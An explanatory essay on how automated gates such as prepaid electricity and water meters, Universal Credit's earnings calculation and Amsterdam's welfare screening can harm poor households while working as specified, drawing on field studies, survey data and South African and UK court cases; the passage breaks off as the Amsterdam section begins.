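# How automated systems that work as specified can harm poor people: evidence from prepaid meters, benefits and credit

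## What it means for a system to work as specified and still do harm

A prepaid electricity meter supplies power only while it holds credit that the household bought in advance. *Protecting First Nations communities from frequent power disconnections in Australia's hottest regions* (Longden, Thorburn and Pigram, 2025) reports that over 15,000 Australian households, mostly in remote First Nations communities, buy electricity this way. If one of them runs out of credit on a 42 °C afternoon, the meter cuts the supply almost at once, and the air conditioner and refrigerator stop. The household may have no money until the end of the week. AAP's *Prepaid electricity leaving vulnerable people powerless* reports that 41 per cent of customers in a recent study mentioned waiting for pay day before topping up.

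A prepaid meter that cuts off a household's electricity when its credit runs out is working as specified. Western Sydney University (2025) told an inquiry on energy, food and water security that these cut-offs result from a way of paying that prevents large debts "at a potentially huge cost to households", with no bill reminder and no chance to arrange a payment plan. They are unrelated to blackouts or the stability of the grid. Longden and colleagues counted over 440,000 cut-offs in a single year among 8,878 households, about 49 each, and the rate more than doubles in extreme heat. RTRFM's *Don't Switch Us Off This Summer* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 campaigners were still asking governments and retailers for protection during heatwaves.

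Benefits agencies, identity schemes and lenders also run systems that do what their designers asked and still leave poor people worse off.

A *specification* is the written or coded statement of what a system must do and how its success is measured. A system can meet its specification and still go badly wrong if nobody wrote down the condition that mattered. In *Monitoring and Metering*, Ross Anderson (2020), a security engineer who worked on South Africa's prepaid meters, gives an example in which the loss fell on the utilities. Children in Soweto noticed that one make of meter jumped to maximum credit whenever the mains voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts, and they soon began throwing steel chains over the power lines to lower the voltage. The manufacturer had missed the fault because no one had specified a test at low voltage. It had to pull out 100,000 meters and nearly went bankrupt.

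The *deployment context* is everything around a system that affects its results, including the people it acts on, the data, the staff, the rules, the deadlines and the ways to appeal. For a prepaid meter, it includes the shop that sells the credit. The South African utility Eskom notes in *Prepayment Operation* that a bill sent out two days late leaves nobody without electricity, whereas a sales point that is down for two days causes real trouble. In July 2026, a system malfunction at a rural cooperative in Kentucky left many prepaid customers unable to pay (Searcy, 2026, *Power outage leaves prepaid customers scrambling at rural electric cooperative*). The context also includes regulation. According to SBS, Australian regulators overseeing similar prepaid schemes in cities decided that a cut-off at zero credit would be too harsh, while regulators in remote communities prioritized getting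 the bills paid.

An *automated gate* is a system that grants, withholds or stops something a person needs, with little or no human judgment in each case. Examples include a prepaid meter and a program that suspends a benefit payment when records in two databases don't match.

*Distributive harm* is loss that falls more heavily on people with less, even when the system applies the same rule to everyone. Prepaid electricity in Cape Town can cause this harm without anyone being refused service. Every prepaid customer has to go and buy a code, but poorer households buy smaller amounts more often. Early results in the International Growth Centre's *The effect of pre-paid electricity metering on the poor* suggest that they do so because they are short of cash, and that they spend significant time and effort on it. A household that can afford a month's electricity in one purchase has to buy a code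 only once a month.

### How a prepaid meter works

The customer gives the meter number and pays at a supermarket, kiosk or cash machine, or on a website. *Charging Ahead* (Jack and Smith, 2016) describes the most common type of system, in which the seller's computer returns an encrypted code and the customer types it into a keypad at home. The meter then adds the purchased units to its balance.

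The code, or token, is usually 20 digits long, and it is an instruction in disguise: this meter, dispense 50 kilowatt-hours. The designers wanted a token that nobody could forge, that would not work in a neighbour's meter and that would not work twice. In the original scheme, Anderson explains, the seller held a master key for the neighbourhood and derived a separate key for each meter by encrypting the meter's identity number under the master key:

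K_meter = encrypt(meter number, using K_master)

The meter holds the same derived key, so a token made for it won't work in any other meter. A serial number or random number in the token prevents it from being used twice. These rules became the Standard Transfer Specification, which the STS Association's *Introduction to the Standard Transfer Specification (STS)* defines as a secure message protocol between the point of sale and the meter. By December 2019, 68 million meters in 98 countries used it. According to the STS Association's *Standard Transfer Specification Brochure* (2026), the latest edition adds newer encryption and allows a token to carry an amount of money instead of kilowatt-hours, for meters that work out the tariff themselves.

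From then on the balance only falls. The meter displays what is left, and many models flash or beep when it gets low. A warning helps less when consumption is high. *Temperature extremes exacerbate energy insecurity for Indigenous communities in remote Australia* (Longden, Quilty and colleagues, 2022) notes that keeping a home at a safe temperature can use up a household's means so fast that disconnection comes with little warning. At zero, the meter cuts the power. The industry calls this *self-disconnection*. The term is odd because a switch cuts the power, but it does reflect the fact that no utility employee made a decision that day. Meters of this type usually do not communicate with the grid, so their operators have records of purchases but not of when homes lost power. Smart meters, which send readings over a communications link, can supply that record, and a utility can switch many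 of them into prepayment mode remotely.

Some countries protect prepayment customers whose credit runs out. In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem (2020) required suppliers to identify customers who were self-disconnecting and to offer every prepayment customer two kinds of temporary credit. Emergency credit is usually about £10, according to Citizens Advice's *You can't afford to top up your prepayment meter*. "Friendly-hours" credit keeps the power on at night, at weekends and on public holidays. Suppliers must also offer additional support credit to vulnerable customers who have run out or are about to. All of this credit is a loan, and Ofgem's *Regulatory expectations on suppliers’ use of Additional Support Credit* (2025) states that customers should repay the additional support credit at a rate that suits their circumstances.

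The British technical specification for smart meters turns most of this into arithmetic. In the version that the Smart Energy Code Company's *MP244 ‘Device Alerts for Smart Meter credit replenishment’* reproduces, with some proposed additions, the sequence runs as follows:

1. When the balance drops below one threshold, the meter offers emergency credit.
2. When the balance reaches a lower threshold, the meter starts to use up the emergency credit, if the customer has activated it.
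3. When that is gone too, the meter disables the supply, unless the date and time fall inside a stored "non-disablement calendar". During those hours the power stays on and the balance goes on falling.
4. After a cut-off, the meter continues to deduct the standing charge, a fixed daily fee. Depending on a setting, it may continue to deduct instalments of old debt as well.
5. Once a payment lifts the balance back above the threshold, the customer can turn the supply on again.

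Suppose a household uses £10 of emergency credit and then goes three days without power. If the standing charge is 50p a day (an illustrative figure), the meter correctly calculates that the household owes £11.50, which it must pay before it can buy any new electricity.

Most prepaid meters contain no AI. They subtract, compare and switch, and no step in that sequence is a prediction. Any harm they do must therefore have a cause other than a wrong prediction, and a more accurate model would not fix it. This makes them useful evidence about automated systems in general, because when a fraud or credit model harms someone, it is natural to suspect a wrong prediction and hope that a more accurate model would put things right.

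Utilities use AI, or plan to, in other parts of their business. India had installed 65 million smart meters by April 2026, against a target of 250 million by March 2028, according to a ratings agency's count cited in Free Press Journal's *India's 25 Crore Smart Meter Dream Hits A Deadline Crunch* (2026). In October 2026 Indian ministers called for AI in the power grid to improve its management, plan maintenance before equipment fails and forecast outages, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance* (2026). It is less clear how soon this will work at scale. Subramaniam (2026), in *From Meters to Machine Learning*, surveyed utilities in the states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha and concluded that the timing will depend on digital infrastructure, data that different systems can share and in-house skills. Better outage forecasts would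 help every customer, including those on prepaid meters, but the meters would still cut off supply when the credit runs out.

### Three kinds of gate

A prepaid meter cuts off the supply when the balance reaches zero. This rule requires only an accurate balance, so the supply stops whether a family has no money or forgot to go to the shop to top up.

*Data matching* compares records from two sources to find people whose circumstances may have changed. A benefits agency might compare the income a claimant declared with the income an employer reported to the tax office. A mismatch may mean that the claimant earned more than they declared. But the agency can also draw that conclusion wrongly from two correct records, because one covers a month and the other a year, or because a name is spelled differently in each.

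A *risk score* is a number from a statistical model that ranks people by predicted fraud, default or error. Mistakes about individuals are part of the design. If a lender refuses everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 20 per cent, and the model is perfectly calibrated, then three quarters of the people with a score of 25 per cent would have repaid. Only risk scores involve prediction, so only with them does a model's accuracy directly affect who gets hurt.

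Real programmes often combine these. An agency may use a risk score to choose whom to check, match that person's data, and then apply a fixed rule that stops the payment if no reply arrives within a set number of days.

### Two kinds of error, and how to weigh them

A gate can refuse or stop something for a person who is entitled to it (*wrongful exclusion*) or give something to a person who is not (*wrongful payment*). Reducing one error usually increases the other, because the gate uses only a few facts about each person, and those facts can be the same for someone who is entitled and someone who is not.

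Suppose an agency receives 1,000 benefit claims, of which 900 are valid, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. If it stops every claim that scores above 80, it might catch 40 of the invalid claims and stop 18 of the valid ones. If it lowers the threshold to 60, it might catch 70 and stop 90. Wrongful payments would then fall from 60 to 30, and wrongful exclusions would rise from 18 to 90. The same thing happens without a model when an office asks for one more document, since some honest claimants do not have it. Both errors can fall together only if the agency gets better information, or if its screening was so badly designed that it could reduce both with the information it already had.

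Counting errors treats each as equal to every other. A simple measure of harm weights them instead:

H = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ × wᵢ

For each person i, p is the chance of wrongful exclusion, L is the money lost and w is the weight of each pound to that person. The sum runs over everyone the system affects.

The weight needs an assumption. A common one is logarithmic utility, on which welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that a loss of 10 per cent hurts equally at any income. A person with monthly income y who loses L then loses ln(y) − ln(y − L) in welfare, which is the product L × w in the formula. For a loss of £100 in one month:

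- on £600, ln(600) − ln(500) = 0.182
- on £3,000, ln(3,000) − ln(2,900) = 0.034

Under logarithmic utility, a moderate assumption, losing £100 reduces the poorer household's utility about 5.4 times as much as the richer household's. The ratio is 29 if utility is −1/y, which gives more weight to losses at low incomes, and 1 if every pound counts the same for everyone.

An overall error rate hides all this. Take three systems, each serving 500 households on £600 and 500 on £3,000, where every wrongful exclusion costs £100:

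| System | Excluded, on £600 | Excluded, on £3,000 | Error rate | Harm H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 2.0% | 2.16 |
| B | 18 | 2 | 2.0% | 3.35 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 1.5% | 2.73 |

Systems A and B have the same error rate, but B does 55 per cent more harm. System C is the most accurate of the three, but it still does about a quarter more harm than A.

The measure leaves out the cost of wrongful payments, and it puts everything in money, which is a poor proxy for a night without cooling. The value of p also depends on who is considered entitled to what. Under the prepaid meter's specification, a household with no credit is entitled to no electricity, so p is zero for everybody and the measured harm is zero even on the hottest day of the year. Getting any other figure requires a standard from outside the specification, such as a rule that nobody should lose power above 40 °C, and people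 can reasonably disagree about which standard to use.

There are four competing explanations of such harm. Defenders of prepayment and automated checks argue that these systems on balance help poor households, by keeping them out of debt and making it affordable to serve them, and that the hardship existed before the meters. A second view blames the specification for omitting something that the designers can add. System safety researchers, who study accidents in which every component worked, look at how and where an operator runs the system. The fourth explanation is that the harm follows from the operator's purpose. On this view, a utility that buys prepaid meters to secure its revenue has got what it wanted and will resist any repair that costs it money.

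## The case that prepayment and automated checks help poor households

Defenders of prepayment argue that it makes utilities more willing to connect poor households that have no electricity. A utility pays to run the wire, read the meter and send the bill. If the customer can't pay, the utility either writes off the debt or pays a crew to disconnect the house. A utility that expects this from poor neighbourhoods will avoid connecting them, and Jack and Smith point out that it often does so by charging a connection fee that poor households can't afford. Prepayment removes this risk because customers can't run up a debt. The defenders' best example is South Africa, where fewer than a third of people had electricity in 1990 and roughly 80 per cent of households had it by 2011. Prepaid meters helped utilities collect revenue from the newly connected homes.

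On this view, prepayment helps the household too. Monthly bills vary and may arrive when a family has no money. Beyen, Jeuland and colleagues (2022), in *Prepaid meters and household electricity use behaviours*, count this mismatch between bills and irregular incomes among the problems that prepayment could ease in countries such as Ethiopia. A family that earns its income day by day can buy electricity the same way, which also keeps it out of debt. Citizens Advice reported in *Future of Prepayment* (June 2026) that British customers in arrears with no repayment arrangement owed an average of £3,285 for gas and electricity, up 86 per cent in three years. Other customers cover the cost of arrears through their own bills.

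Defenders can make the same argument for other automated systems. A lender who can lock a phone remotely when the instalments stop can lend to people with no credit history, and a benefits agency that saves money by checking claims cheaply can spend the savings on people who are entitled to benefits. If strict enforcement is what makes a service affordable, removing it might leave poor people without the service. Prepaid electricity is a good test of this argument because researchers have measured what happened when a city imposed it on people who already had a monthly bill.

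### The Cape Town experiment

Simple comparisons of prepaid and billed customers are hard to interpret because people who choose prepayment may already be careful with electricity. Cape Town, however, gave customers no choice when it began replacing the last billed meters in some poorer suburbs in late 2014 so that it could drop whole meter-reading routes. The city wrote to each household that it would lose its supply unless it booked an appointment within 15 days, and later extended the deadline by another 15 days.

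Jack and Smith divided 4,246 customers into 27 areas of about 150 neighbours each, 13 of them in the suburb of Mitchells Plain, and arranged with the city to randomise the order in which the contractor visited the areas. They used the areas still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the new meters.

The average household had a refrigerator, a television and an electric water heater, so these were not Cape Town's poorest residents. But in Mitchells Plain 42 per cent of residents had a monthly income below $300, and the median household spent 8 to 10 per cent of its income on electricity. Customers paid over half of their bills late, and on average they paid for electricity about 100 days after using it.

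The main estimate comes from an equation that follows each customer over time:

daily use = α + β × prepaid + month effect + tariff effect + customer effect + error

The prepaid variable is 0 before the switch and 1 after it, so β is the change that the switch caused. The customer effect controls for permanent features of a household, such as the size of the house, and the month effect controls for anything that affected all customers at once, such as winter. Some households delayed or avoided the switch, so the researchers also ran a version that used the date the contractor started work in each area.

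Electricity use fell by 1.9 to 2.2 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 13 per cent, and stayed down for the following year. J-PAL's *Prepaid Electricity Meters to Decrease Electricity Use and Recover Utility Revenue* summarises a later version of the study, which covers 4,175 customers and reports a fall of 14 per cent. Households in cheaper homes cut their use by more than others, both in kilowatt-hours and as a share of their earlier use.

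With only 27 areas, randomisation left property values unbalanced between early and late areas, so the result depends heavily on the customer effects. Still, use had followed similar trends across areas for almost three years beforehand, and the researchers found no effect when they pretended the switch had happened a year earlier.

The city also made a mistake that affected customers who tended to be poorer. Its "Lifeline" tariff gave low users up to 60 free kilowatt-hours a month, but new meters defaulted to the ordinary tariff, and staff had to restore the Lifeline tariff by hand. Of 1,335 Lifeline customers, 981 were on the wrong tariff for at least part of the month after the switch. Staff corrected most cases within three months, but some lasted considerably longer. The fall in electricity use hardly changes when the researchers leave these customers out.

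### What the city gained

In simplified form, a customer's value to the utility in one month is:

V = R ÷ (1 + i)^s − C − b

R is the amount the customer eventually pays, s is the number of months between use and payment, and i is the monthly interest rate. C is the cost of the electricity and b is the cost of collecting payment. Prepayment changes everything in the formula except i.

Lower sales cost the city money. The average customer had owed about $52 a month and now owed almost $7 less, while the city saved only about $3 on electricity it no longer had to buy. Other savings helped to offset this loss of about $4. Reading the meter and preparing the bill had cost $1.74 a month per customer. Disconnecting and reconnecting a non-payer had cost $120, of which the customer paid only $30, and this expense averaged 89 cents a month across all customers. Bad debts had cost another 84 cents.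 Payment also arrived 75 to 85 days sooner, and the city values earlier payment at 8 per cent a year. The shops that sell the codes took a small commission, which slightly reduced these savings.

Together, these averages leave the city close to breaking even. In Jack and Smith's full calculation, which covers only customers whose meters the contractor replaced, the return is about 10 per cent higher on prepayment, enough to pay for a $66 meter in a little over seven years. Nearly half of the gain comes from customers paying earlier. The gain would have been around 33 per cent if customers had kept using as much as before.

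The city gained most from switching customers to prepayment when they used little, lived in cheaper homes, paid late or had a history of disconnection. It lost money by switching those who usually paid on time. This supports the defenders' central claim that prepayment makes poor customers more worthwhile to serve, even in a well-run utility whose customers eventually paid about 98 per cent of what they owed. Utilities with more bad debt or higher borrowing costs should gain more.

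An experiment on people who already had electricity can't show whether a utility then connects more poor households. South Africa's electrification drive followed the end of apartheid, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the meters. Jack and Smith argue that the proper comparison may often be between prepaid electricity and none. That is fair for a village waiting for a connection, but in Mitchells Plain the alternative to prepayment was the monthly bill that people already had.

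### Why households used less

A 13 per cent fall in use could mean that people turned off lights in empty rooms or that they stopped heating the house. Jack and Smith write that prepayment changes too many things to allow "a clear accounting of consumer welfare" in their setting. They suggest several causes of the fall without choosing among them, and which one is right matters a great deal to the household.

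Some customers may have cut back because they now had to pay. A household that could ignore its bill for months was in practice getting electricity for less than the official price, and the prepaid meter ended that. Such a household is worse off, but its neighbours benefit, since somebody has to cover unpaid bills. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Customers who often paid late cut back by more than punctual ones, but customers with several unpaid bills or a past disconnection did not.

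Late payment was also a loan. At $52 a month, a delay of 100 days meant the average customer owed the city about $170 at any time. At 8 per cent a year, waiting for that money cost the city a little over $1 a month. A household that had to borrow the same sum from a moneylender at 5 per cent a month (an illustrative rate) would pay $8.50 a month in interest. Losing the loan could therefore hurt the household much more than it helped the city. Defenders of prepayment reply that the loan was the problem, because people who find it hard to save can fall behind on a bill that changes every month and their debt then grows.

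The most favourable explanation for lower energy use under prepayment is that households pay more attention to what they use. The old meter was outside and hard to read, whereas the new one has an indoor display, and every purchase reminds the household of the cost. A family that notices what its water heater costs and turns it down saves money and gives up little that it valued.

Households on prepaid meters may use less electricity because they are thrifty, or because their credit runs out and they go without. Researchers can't tell which from the Cape Town data, because the city recorded purchases, and they converted these into daily use by assuming that each purchase lasted evenly until the next. A household that bought 18 kilowatt-hours, used them up in two days and spent the third day without power would appear in the data as using a steady 6 kilowatt-hours a day. Only records of disconnections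 could show how common days without power are.

Prepayment also shifts work from the utility to the customer. The city saves $1.74 a month per customer because it no longer reads meters or posts bills, but each customer makes an average of 12.6 purchases a month. The city therefore saves about 14 cents per purchase. If each purchase takes 15 minutes, an illustrative figure, the customer spends over three hours a month buying electricity. Some households may use less electricity just to delay the next trip to the shop.

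Preliminary results from an experiment with about 800 poor households in Cape Town count against the theory that people buy prepaid electricity in small amounts to stop themselves or their relatives from wasting it. The International Growth Centre's *Pre-paid electricity metering and its effects on the poor* describes the experiment. The researchers gave each household a fairly large transfer, in cash or in electricity vouchers, and delivered some of the vouchers in two halves, three days apart. If small amounts helped with self-control, people should have preferred the split vouchers and used less electricity with them, but they did neither. The typical respondent also preferred a voucher to cash. Since cash can buy a voucher or anything else, this preference is odd unless buying electricity is itself a nuisance.

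### Indonesia: price response and willingness to pay

If attention is the explanation, prepaid customers should react more strongly when the price changes. Indonesia's state electricity company, PLN, switched over 40 million households to prepaid meters, and during those years the government withdrew a subsidy from some PLN customers. Imelda, Abatayo and Resusodarmo (2024) studied this overlap in *Prepayment, Salience, and Welfare*. In their model, a household behaves as if the price were s × P, where P is the true price and s measures how much the household notices it. Prepaid customers have a higher s, so they respond more to a price rise.

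From mid-2014, electricity prices rose by about 35 per cent for homes with a connection of 1,300 volt-amperes (a measure of how much power a home can draw at once). Small businesses with the same size of connection kept their subsidy. The researchers compared how the two groups' electricity use changed from 2013 to 2020, separately for prepaid and billed customers. Relative to the businesses, billed homes cut their use by about 4 per cent and prepaid homes by about 17 per cent.

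The price elasticity of use, meaning the percentage change in use for each 1 per cent change in price, was −0.11 for billed homes and −0.48 for prepaid ones. When the researchers matched prepaid and billed customers whose initial use was more similar, the elasticities were −0.08 and −0.20, so it is safer to conclude that prepaid customers were at least twice as responsive to price. Among customers whose price did not change, prepaid and billed use followed similar trends.

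A shortage of cash could produce the same pattern. A household that spends a fixed sum on electricity every week gets 26 per cent fewer units after a 35 per cent price rise, however attentive it is. Imelda and colleagues think this unlikely to be the main cause, because electricity takes only 2 to 5 per cent of household spending in Indonesia and customers can buy small amounts. That is reasonable for the homes they studied, which had 1,300 volt-ampere connections, enough to run an air conditioner. Poorer homes have connections of 450 or 900. The researchers found similar results for homes with 900, but the government had raised the price only for those it judged better off. In Mitchells Plain, where electricity took 8 to 10 per cent of the median household's income, the cash explanation is harder to dismiss.

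The researchers also measured how much people valued their meters, with real money at stake. In August 2022, 1,104 members of an online panel chose between keeping their present type of meter and having PLN told that they wanted the other type. Each option came with 40,000 rupiah, about $2.69. The researchers then reduced the payment on the chosen option step by step to see when people would switch, and paid out on the choices of 200 participants. Between 70 and 80 per cent of prepaid users would rather forgo the full payment than go back to monthly bills, and most preferred to stay on prepayment even if PLN had initiated the change. They particularly liked no longer getting unexpected bills. A purely hypothetical version of the question produced implausible answers, with the average compensation people wanted for switching back exceeding a hundred billion dollars.

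This is solid evidence that many people who can comfortably afford electricity prefer to prepay, and critics of prepayment should take it seriously. It is much weaker evidence about people who are short of cash. Only homeowners could take part, and the average respondent's household spent about half of its income. Most agreed that they always had money on hand for a top-up. Those who valued their prepaid meter were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that the two meters charge different prices.

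Willingness to pay depends on how much money a person has. Under logarithmic utility, if a household on $100 a month would give up $1 to avoid a nuisance, a household on $1,000 would give up $10 to avoid the same one. Adding up the dollars therefore gives the poorer household's trouble a tenth of the weight. Someone who needs $2.69 for dinner may accept a meter they like less to get the money. The average can also be positive even if a few people suffer serious losses. While 699 of the prepaid users would give up money to keep their meters, 89 would not.

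### Satisfaction among British prepayment customers

British prepayment customers are a better guide to people under financial strain. Ofgem's *Energy Consumer Satisfaction Survey* (2026) classes 34 per cent of them as highly financially vulnerable, compared with 18 per cent of all customers. Customers in this group can't save, couldn't pay an unexpected £900 and are borrowing more than usual. The table shows the percentage of customers satisfied with their supplier.

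| | Aug–Sep 2023 | Jan–Feb 2024 | Jul 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jul–Aug 2025 | Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | 66 | 68 | 80 | 80 | 85 | 79 |
| Direct debit | 71 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| Standard credit | 64 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 82 | 75 |

Customers on standard credit pay each bill after it arrives, as the Cape Town households did before the switch. In these surveys they have never been more satisfied than prepayment customers, and have usually been less satisfied. In January 2026, 45 per cent of them reported an unexpectedly high bill and a quarter had fallen behind on their bills. They also pay more. The Association of Meter Operators' *Energy Price Cap* lists a typical annual bill of £1,772 on standard credit for April to June 2026, compared with £1,597 on prepayment.

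Satisfaction among prepayment customers fell from 85 to 79 per cent between summer 2025 and January 2026. Ofgem's *Customers' satisfaction with their supplier* (2026) cautions that the two surveys took place in different seasons, and the fall since January 2025 was one point. But satisfaction did not fall similarly the previous winter. Ofgem suggests that money troubles contributed. The share of prepayment customers "doing well" financially dropped from 44 to 29 per cent over the same months.

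The question is about the supplier, however, and a customer who likes the company may still run out of credit. Citizens Advice notes that prepayment customers have historically been more satisfied than others, but that more people now ask it for help with self-disconnection than before the energy crisis. It calls 2023 a turning point, when evidence of severe harm led to much stronger protection. Prepayment customers also no longer pay a premium under the price cap. From autumn 2023 to July 2024, satisfaction rose by 14 points among prepayment customers and by 8 points in each of the other two groups. Other things changed in those months, but the timing suggests that people's view of prepayment depends a good deal on its terms.

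## The case that the specification is at fault and can be repaired

If people's view of prepayment depends on its terms, better terms might remove the harm. On this view, if a system meets its specification and still hurts people, the specification is faulty. It omits something that matters or measures it in the wrong unit, and should be corrected. The Soweto meters needed a test at low voltage, and a benefit or a water supply that harms poor people needs a similar correction.

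An automated system applies one rule to every case, so correcting the specification once reaches everyone the old rule hurt, whereas retraining several thousand caseworkers takes a long time and may not work. The view that the specification is at fault also accounts for harm that nobody intended. Its weakness is that it can explain too much, because once harm has happened anyone can call it a missing requirement. To test the view, its supporters would have to name the missing condition in terms the operator can measure. The operator would then add that condition, change nothing else, and see whether the harm stops.

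### Johannesburg's free water allowance

In 2001 Johannesburg began to give every account holder 6,000 litres of free water a month. Residents of Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, had until then owed a flat monthly charge, which many did not pay, and a lot of water leaked from corroded pipes. From 2004 the city replaced Phiri's pipes and installed prepaid water meters. Once a household used up its free water, the meter shut off the supply until someone bought credit or the next month began.

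The amount came from a national minimum standard of 25 litres per person per day or 6,000 litres per household per month. The two figures agree for a household of eight:

25 litres × 8 people × 30 days = 6,000 litres

But the city gave the same allowance to every plot with a connection, and in Phiri tenants often lived in small dwellings behind the main house and shared its water. A plot with 16 people got 6,000 ÷ (16 × 30) = 12.5 litres per person per day, about enough to flush a toilet once. Lindiwe Mazibuko's plot held 20 people, which left 10 litres each, and the free water lasted her household half the month. Poorer households tended to be larger, so they got the least water per person.

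Mazibuko and four other residents sued. In *Mazibuko and Others v City of Johannesburg and Others* (2008), Judge Tsoka of the High Court of South Africa declared the prepaid meters unlawful and ordered the city to provide 50 litres of water per person per day. He accepted the national standard as a minimum that a city with enough money should exceed. He wrote that both sides agreed that households in Phiri averaged at least 16 people, counting everyone on the plot. The 50-litre figure came from the residents' expert, Peter Gleick, who allowed 5 litres for drinking, 20 for sanitation, 15 for bathing and 10 for preparing food. The judge noted that people with HIV need more water than others, and he found that the city could afford the increase.

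The Supreme Court of Appeal lowered the figure to 42 litres. Then the Constitutional Court of South Africa, in *Lindiwe Mazibuko vs City of Johannesburg* (2009), set aside both orders and found the allowance reasonable and the meters lawful. Justice O'Regan gave two main reasons for refusing to name any quantity. First, the constitution obliges the state to take reasonable measures, within its resources, to achieve access to sufficient water over time, but does not entitle anyone to a fixed amount at once. Second, she thought legislators and officials could judge better than a court how much was enough, and voters could hold them to account for it. The Constitutional Court's synopsis of the case adds that the residents had not clearly proved the amount they asked for.

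The courts also used different numbers of people, which changes the result a great deal:

| People sharing 6,000 litres a month | Litres per person per day |
|---|---|
| 3.2 (average Johannesburg household, 2001 census) | 62.5 |
| 8.8 (average plot in Phiri, 2001 census) | 22.7 |
| 16 (household in Phiri, according to the High Court) | 12.5 |
| 20 (Mazibuko's plot) | 10.0 |

The Constitutional Court relied mainly on the city-wide average of 3.2 people per household. By that measure, the allowance was more generous than the 50 litres per person the residents wanted, and it was sufficient for the 80 per cent of households with four people or fewer. But the city set the allowance per connection, and two or three households often shared one. By the court's own census figure, the allowance did not provide even 25 litres per person on the average plot in Phiri.

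The judges knew this, but they accepted the city's evidence that people moved too often for officials to keep count of who lived on each plot. A larger allowance for every plot would have been a crude substitute. To provide 50 litres a day to each of 16 people on one plot, the city would have to give every plot 24,000 litres a month, and a family of three would then get 267 litres each a day.

The city measured litres per plot, although people drink and wash individually, and it could not correct this directly because it did not know how many people lived on each plot. From July 2007 it made a partial repair by giving households that registered as poor another 4,000 free litres a month, which brought a plot of 16 people up to 20.8 litres each a day. Only 118,000 households had registered by that January, although at least 500,000 appeared to qualify, and a city official told the court that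 many people dislike presenting themselves as poor. The city also allocated the extra water per plot, however many people lived there. The residents lost their case, but O'Regan wrote that the policy might well have been unreasonable if the city had never revised it, and that the lawsuit may have prompted the revision.

### Universal Credit and the early payday

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, whether or not they have a job. A computer calculates each award monthly from the earnings that employers report to the tax authority. The month, called an assessment period, begins on the date in the month when the person first claimed. Parents, and people whose health limits their ability to work, have a *work allowance*, which is the amount they can earn before their benefit falls. In 2018 they lost 63p of benefit for each pound they earned above it.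 This is the taper rate, t in the formula:

award = M − t × (E − A)

M is the maximum award, E is the pay reported in the period and A is the work allowance. If E is less than A, the computer deducts nothing.

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, earned £472 a month. Her maximum award was about £950 and her work allowance was £192. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month, and her assessment periods began on the last day of the month. Whenever that day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her pay arrived a little early and landed in the previous period, which often contained a payment already. The new period then usually contained none. The formula gives these awards:

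| | Pay counted | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Period with one payday | £472 | £773.60 |
| Period with two paydays | £944 | £476.24 |
| Period with no payday | £0 | £950.00 |

Two ordinary periods bring her £1,547.20 in benefit. A period with two paydays and a period with none bring £1,426.24, although she has earned exactly the same. Subtracting the deductions shows where the money went:

loss = t(2E − A) − 2t(E − A) = t × A = 0.63 × £192 = £120.96

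Johnson could use only one allowance against two months' pay, and in the period without pay she had no earnings to use the other against. The loss is the same at any wage above the allowance, as long as the award does not fall to zero. In 2018 someone with her dates had four periods without a payday and lost about £484 as a result. Johnson put her loss at £500 a year and told the court that she needed the money to meet her daughter's basic needs.

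The monthly swings did further damage. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant whose awards ranged from £55 to over £900, fell about £1,800 behind on her rent and had to use a food bank. Claire Woods wanted to become an occupational therapist, but the health service pays its staff on the last working day of the month. She took a secretarial job at a livestock auction instead, because the auction house agreed to pay her in the first week.

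Universal Credit used the real payments and dates, unlike Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged a year's income over fortnights. In 2019 a lower court held that the department had misread and so misapplied the regulations, which in the court's view allowed officials to adjust for an early payday. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). It held that the regulations required officials to count whatever earnings arrived in each period, which the computer did correctly. But it also ruled that no reasonable minister would have left that rule without an exception.

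The government's lawyer accepted that the result was arbitrary but argued that fixing it would cost too much. He said that a complex system needs clear lines and that somebody will always fall on the wrong side of them. Officials estimated that changing the software would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting one claimant's record by hand would take an hour and a half.

Lady Justice Rose replied that everyone knows years ahead when weekends and bank holidays will fall. She could not accept that programmers were unable to make the computer recognise two roughly equal monthly payments. She also found no evidence that anyone had raised early paydays with ministers when they designed the benefit. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants. If each lost one allowance a year, their combined annual loss would be £10.3 million, more than the officials' lowest estimate of the repair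 cost.

The repair took less than five months. From 16 November 2020, *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* allowed the department to move one of two monthly payments that fell in the same period into a different one. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), whose solicitor acted for three of the claimants, explains that this is the period in which the pay would have arrived without the weekend. Each period then contains one payday, and the loss of t × A disappears. The claimants, their employers and monthly assessment did not change, so this is about as clear an example as there could be of repairing a harm by correcting the specification.

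The evidence for that success is arithmetic, because the Department for Work and Pensions planned no formal review of the results. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), which states this, also puts the number affected at under 1 per cent of working claimants. Recovering past losses was harder. In 2021 a tribunal upheld four decisions that had given one claimant £0 in periods with two paydays, and the decisions were overturned only after a further appeal, *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (Upper Tribunal, 2023).

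The new rule also leaves out people paid weekly, fortnightly or every four weeks, as the Down's Syndrome Association's *Changes from 16 November* warns. The gap is limited, because someone paid every four weeks has at least one payday in every assessment period and so never wastes a whole allowance by having no pay. But about once a year two paydays fall in the same period, and the award for that period still drops sharply.

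### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is a harder test of this argument because the city tried to write fairness into the specification before the system went live. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigated.

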